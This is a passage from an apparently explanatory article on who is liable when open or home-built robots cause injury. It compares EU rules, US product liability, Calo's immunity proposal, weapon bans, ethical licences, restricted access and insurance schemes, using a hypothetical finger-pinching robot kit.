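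These duties would fall on the shop if its kit connects to a network. The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so the volunteer has no duty to report. It sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open software meant for commercial products. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but faces no fines under the Act. Most of the manufacturers' other duties are due to start in December 2027.

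### An American court and the same robot

In the United States, product liability varies from state to state. Calo illustrates how it works with a closed robot, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Some owners dressed theirs as a frog and drove it across a road to re-create the video game Frogger. If someone had been hurt, iRobot could have argued that the owner had altered the product.

The seller of an open robot can't easily defend itself by blaming the owner's modifications, because it sells the robot to be modified. It also can't easily claim misuse, because the robot has no set use. The seller's failure to imagine a particular accident may not excuse it, since the law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general type of harm. Calo thinks a court might even count the ease of modifying a robot against its maker.

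But he also cites *Meesler v. Simmons Gun Specialties* (1984), an Oklahoma decision that supports the opposite conclusion. Under that ruling, a manufacturer is not liable if the alteration created the defect and was the real cause of the injury, rather than one of several causes. In the example, the shop would blame the higher cap, the visitor would blame the missing cover, and a jury might have to choose between them.

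Sellers of personal computers escaped most such lawsuits. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses from a faulty product, so someone who loses a term paper when Word freezes generally cannot sue Microsoft for negligence. That protection does not apply when a person is hurt. Calo cites lawsuits over radiation machines with faulty software and over a flight chart that led to a fatal crash.

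The volunteer also has a fairly low risk of liability in the US, because strict product liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A visitor could still claim that the volunteer was negligent.

### Calo's case for limited immunity

Calo proposed that Congress protect makers of open robots from claims over the use an owner chooses, the third-party software the owner runs, and the owner's changes to the hardware, so that lawsuits would not drive companies back to closed robots. If somebody's yard-work program made a robot break a neighbour's fence, the neighbour could not sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer would still be liable if the owner had changed nothing, or if its own negligent design had caused all of the damage. Calo did not want to extend the protection to software companies, and he expected Congress to reconsider it once the industry had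 matured.

In the finger example, the owner runs altered firmware and the shop's design caused only part of the damage. The shop would therefore owe the visitor nothing under Calo's rule but full compensation under the EU directive.

That difference affects what shops build. American courts often use a formula from a 1947 case, in which a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an injury without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that an elbow cover costs $10, that one uncovered kit in 1,000 injures somebody, and that the average loss is $20,000 (all invented). P × L is $20, so the shop should fit the cover. If 60% of the injuries happen on robots that owners have modified, Calo's immunity leaves the shop with only $8 of expected liability, and leaving the cover out becomes cheaper.

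Calo accepts that immunity from lawsuits can weaken the incentive to build safely, so he rejects blanket immunity. He also notes that scholars disagree about how much lawsuits improve safety. Even with immunity, a company may fit a safety cover to protect its reputation.

He modeled the immunity on laws covering websites, small aircraft and guns. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what users post. Another law bars most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun makers and sellers when a gun worked as designed and someone used it unlawfully.

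The comparison with guns is the weakest of these. The owner in the example broke no law by raising the cap, so a statute modelled on the gun law would not protect the shop. Calo's version also covers lawful uses, "no matter how tame or mundane". Congress passed the gun law after years of lawsuits against the industry, whereas Calo knew of no test case over an injury by a general-purpose robot. People who think the gun law leaves victims without a remedy will see the parallel as a reason to refuse immunity.

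In an early version of the idea on the site of a Stanford law centre (Stanford CIS, 2009), Calo wrote that robots should not be treated like guns, whose makers could face liability if the guns were too easy to modify. By 2011 he was instead citing the protection gun makers had won. Supporters of wider immunity have used the same examples. *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016), for instance, argues for extending the broad protection that websites enjoy to other technologies.

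Congress does not seem to have acted on the proposal. Open robots such as the Berkeley humanoid and LeRobot Humanoid appeared anyway, which counts against Calo's prediction. But a university and a software company published those designs, and neither depends on selling thousands of finished robots. Unitree sells robots in volume and restricts changes to them, as Calo would have expected, though it may have other reasons.

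### Rules on where robots go and what they carry

Rules on use have an advantage over rules on manufacture, because every robot has an operator, while a home-built one may have no company behind it. Few such rules exist. Robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska wrote in Asia Times about this gap after a Unitree H1 lunged at a festival crowd in China and nearly headbutted an elderly woman. They found no specific laws for walking robots, and nothing in UK law to stop someone from taking a humanoid to the pub.

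The only guidelines found were Shanghai's, published in summer 2024. They require that robots not threaten human security and that manufacturers train users to operate them ethically. The training requirement does little for a robot printed at home, which has no manufacturer to train its user.

Strathearn and Sobolewska suggest banning people from controlling a robot while drunk or distracted by a phone, and restricting robots in crowded confined spaces and on roofs. These rules would apply equally to bought, modified and home-built robots, and police could enforce them without examining the software, at least while the operator is nearby. They would not have helped the visitor, who was in a private home.

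In a 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots and asked lawmakers to act. Righetti and Boulanin call such efforts "very narrow in scope". The letter commits only the companies that signed it, so it does not restrain someone who builds a robot from downloaded files.

A ban on armed robots could apply to that builder. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023, with Boston Dynamics' support, proposed to ban making, selling or operating a robot fitted with a weapon, with exceptions for uses such as the military and bomb disposal. Such a ban would let police step in before anybody is hurt, which liability law can't do. It would add less after an attack, because existing law already covers the harm. Calo cites *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse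 had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It badly injured a trespasser, who sued and won. The owner of a robot set to attack intruders would presumably lose such a lawsuit too.

### What the publisher of a design can do

A volunteer who dislikes armed robots could forbid them in the licence. Robohub, a robotics site, described an "Ethical Robot License" proposed for this purpose. Righetti and Boulanin write that such terms give a publisher grounds to revoke access, refuse updates, blacklist the offender and perhaps sue. They concede that self-imposed rules may not be legally strong enough to hold anyone accountable, though such rules can apply in any country.

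Such a licence is not open source in the usual sense, because the standard definitions for software and hardware require that anyone may use the work in any field, including weapons. A project that adds the clause can still publish everything, but other projects may be unable to combine its code with theirs. Copyright also protects drawings and code better than it protects a machine built from them, so someone who makes the robot's body from the plans might not infringe copyright. For a small project, I expect the clause would mainly affect companies, because they have lawyers who read licences.

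 Lawyers are no obstacle to a determined builder, who can ignore the clause as easily as he can delete a torque cap.

The publisher could instead control who gets the files. Companies that make DNA to order already check who their customers are and what they want it for, and Righetti and Boulanin suggest something similar for high-risk robot code. The difficulty is that one recipient can pass the files on to everyone. If a project gives them to 1,000 identified people, and each has one chance in 1,000 of posting them publicly, the chance that somebody does is

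1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Identified access works best with a small group, such as a few laboratories testing a new controller. A staged release, in which the project publishes its work in parts and watches for problems, does not depend on lasting secrecy. It gives the developers time to find a fault, such as an elbow that pinches, before thousands of people have printed the part, but the project can't recall what it has already published.

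These measures belong to a wider plan. Righetti and Boulanin make four proposals to the robotics community:

- Teach the risks of misuse in ordinary robotics courses, not in a separate ethics class.
- Reward risk assessment, through funders' conditions, peer review and prizes.
- Limit the spread of high-risk material, by screening papers and restricting access to some code.
- Agree on uses that are off limits, and write them into terms of use.

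Righetti and Boulanin show a simple grid for risk assessment, in which a project team scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. Drone flight software might get 3 for both, giving 9, the highest risk. A small walking robot might get 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving 2. The scores are judgements, and Righetti and Boulanin recommend including people with different views in the scoring.

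Teaching and risk assessment look like the best of the four for open robots, because they cost little and a single university can start them without waiting for agreement. They also help with accidents, although Righetti and Boulanin wrote mainly about weapons and terrorism. A volunteer who had gone through the grid might have noticed the elbow. Screening papers is harder to justify for a design like the Berkeley robot, because it would delay a lot of harmless work to slow down very few people. Nobody has yet tested whether any of the four reduces misuse.

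### When the owner is unknown or has no money

Unlike the visitor, a person struck by a robot in a park may not know who owns it, and many owners could not pay for a serious injury.

| Measure | Nobody can find the owner | The owner has no money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU product liability | The shop pays if the kit was defective and the victim can identify it | The same |
| US product liability | The shop may pay, unless it can blame the alteration | The same |
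| Calo's immunity | No payment if the owner's changes contributed | Only insurance can pay |
| Rules on public use and weapons | No effect until police find the operator | Police can still seize the robot |
| Licence terms | No effect | The publisher can refuse updates and help |
| Identified access | May give police a list of names | No payment |

The EU directive goes furthest to ensure that someone is liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer, from the manufacturer's representative or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the product. If the victim can't identify any of them, he can ask the shop that sold it, which becomes liable if it doesn't name one of them or its own supplier within a month. But if the owner built the robot from free files and the parts she bought were sound, the directive gives the victim no one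 to claim from.

Calo proposed insurance, priced by the robot's strength, mobility and use, and by whether children or strangers come near it. If one robot in 1,000 injured someone each year, with an average claim of €20,000, the premium would have to be at least €20 a year to cover claims. He acknowledged that an owner can insure a harmless robot and later fit a dangerous part. Insurance also depends on knowing who owned the robot, and policies commonly exclude deliberate harm.

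A compensation fund could pay victims even when nobody knows who was responsible. The EU directive allows member states to set up or use such schemes, preferably without public money, when no one is liable or the liable person is insolvent. For robots, a levy on kits and actuators could finance the fund. Drone hobbyists would pay part of it, since they buy the same motors, but a few cents per motor would burden them much less than a licence.
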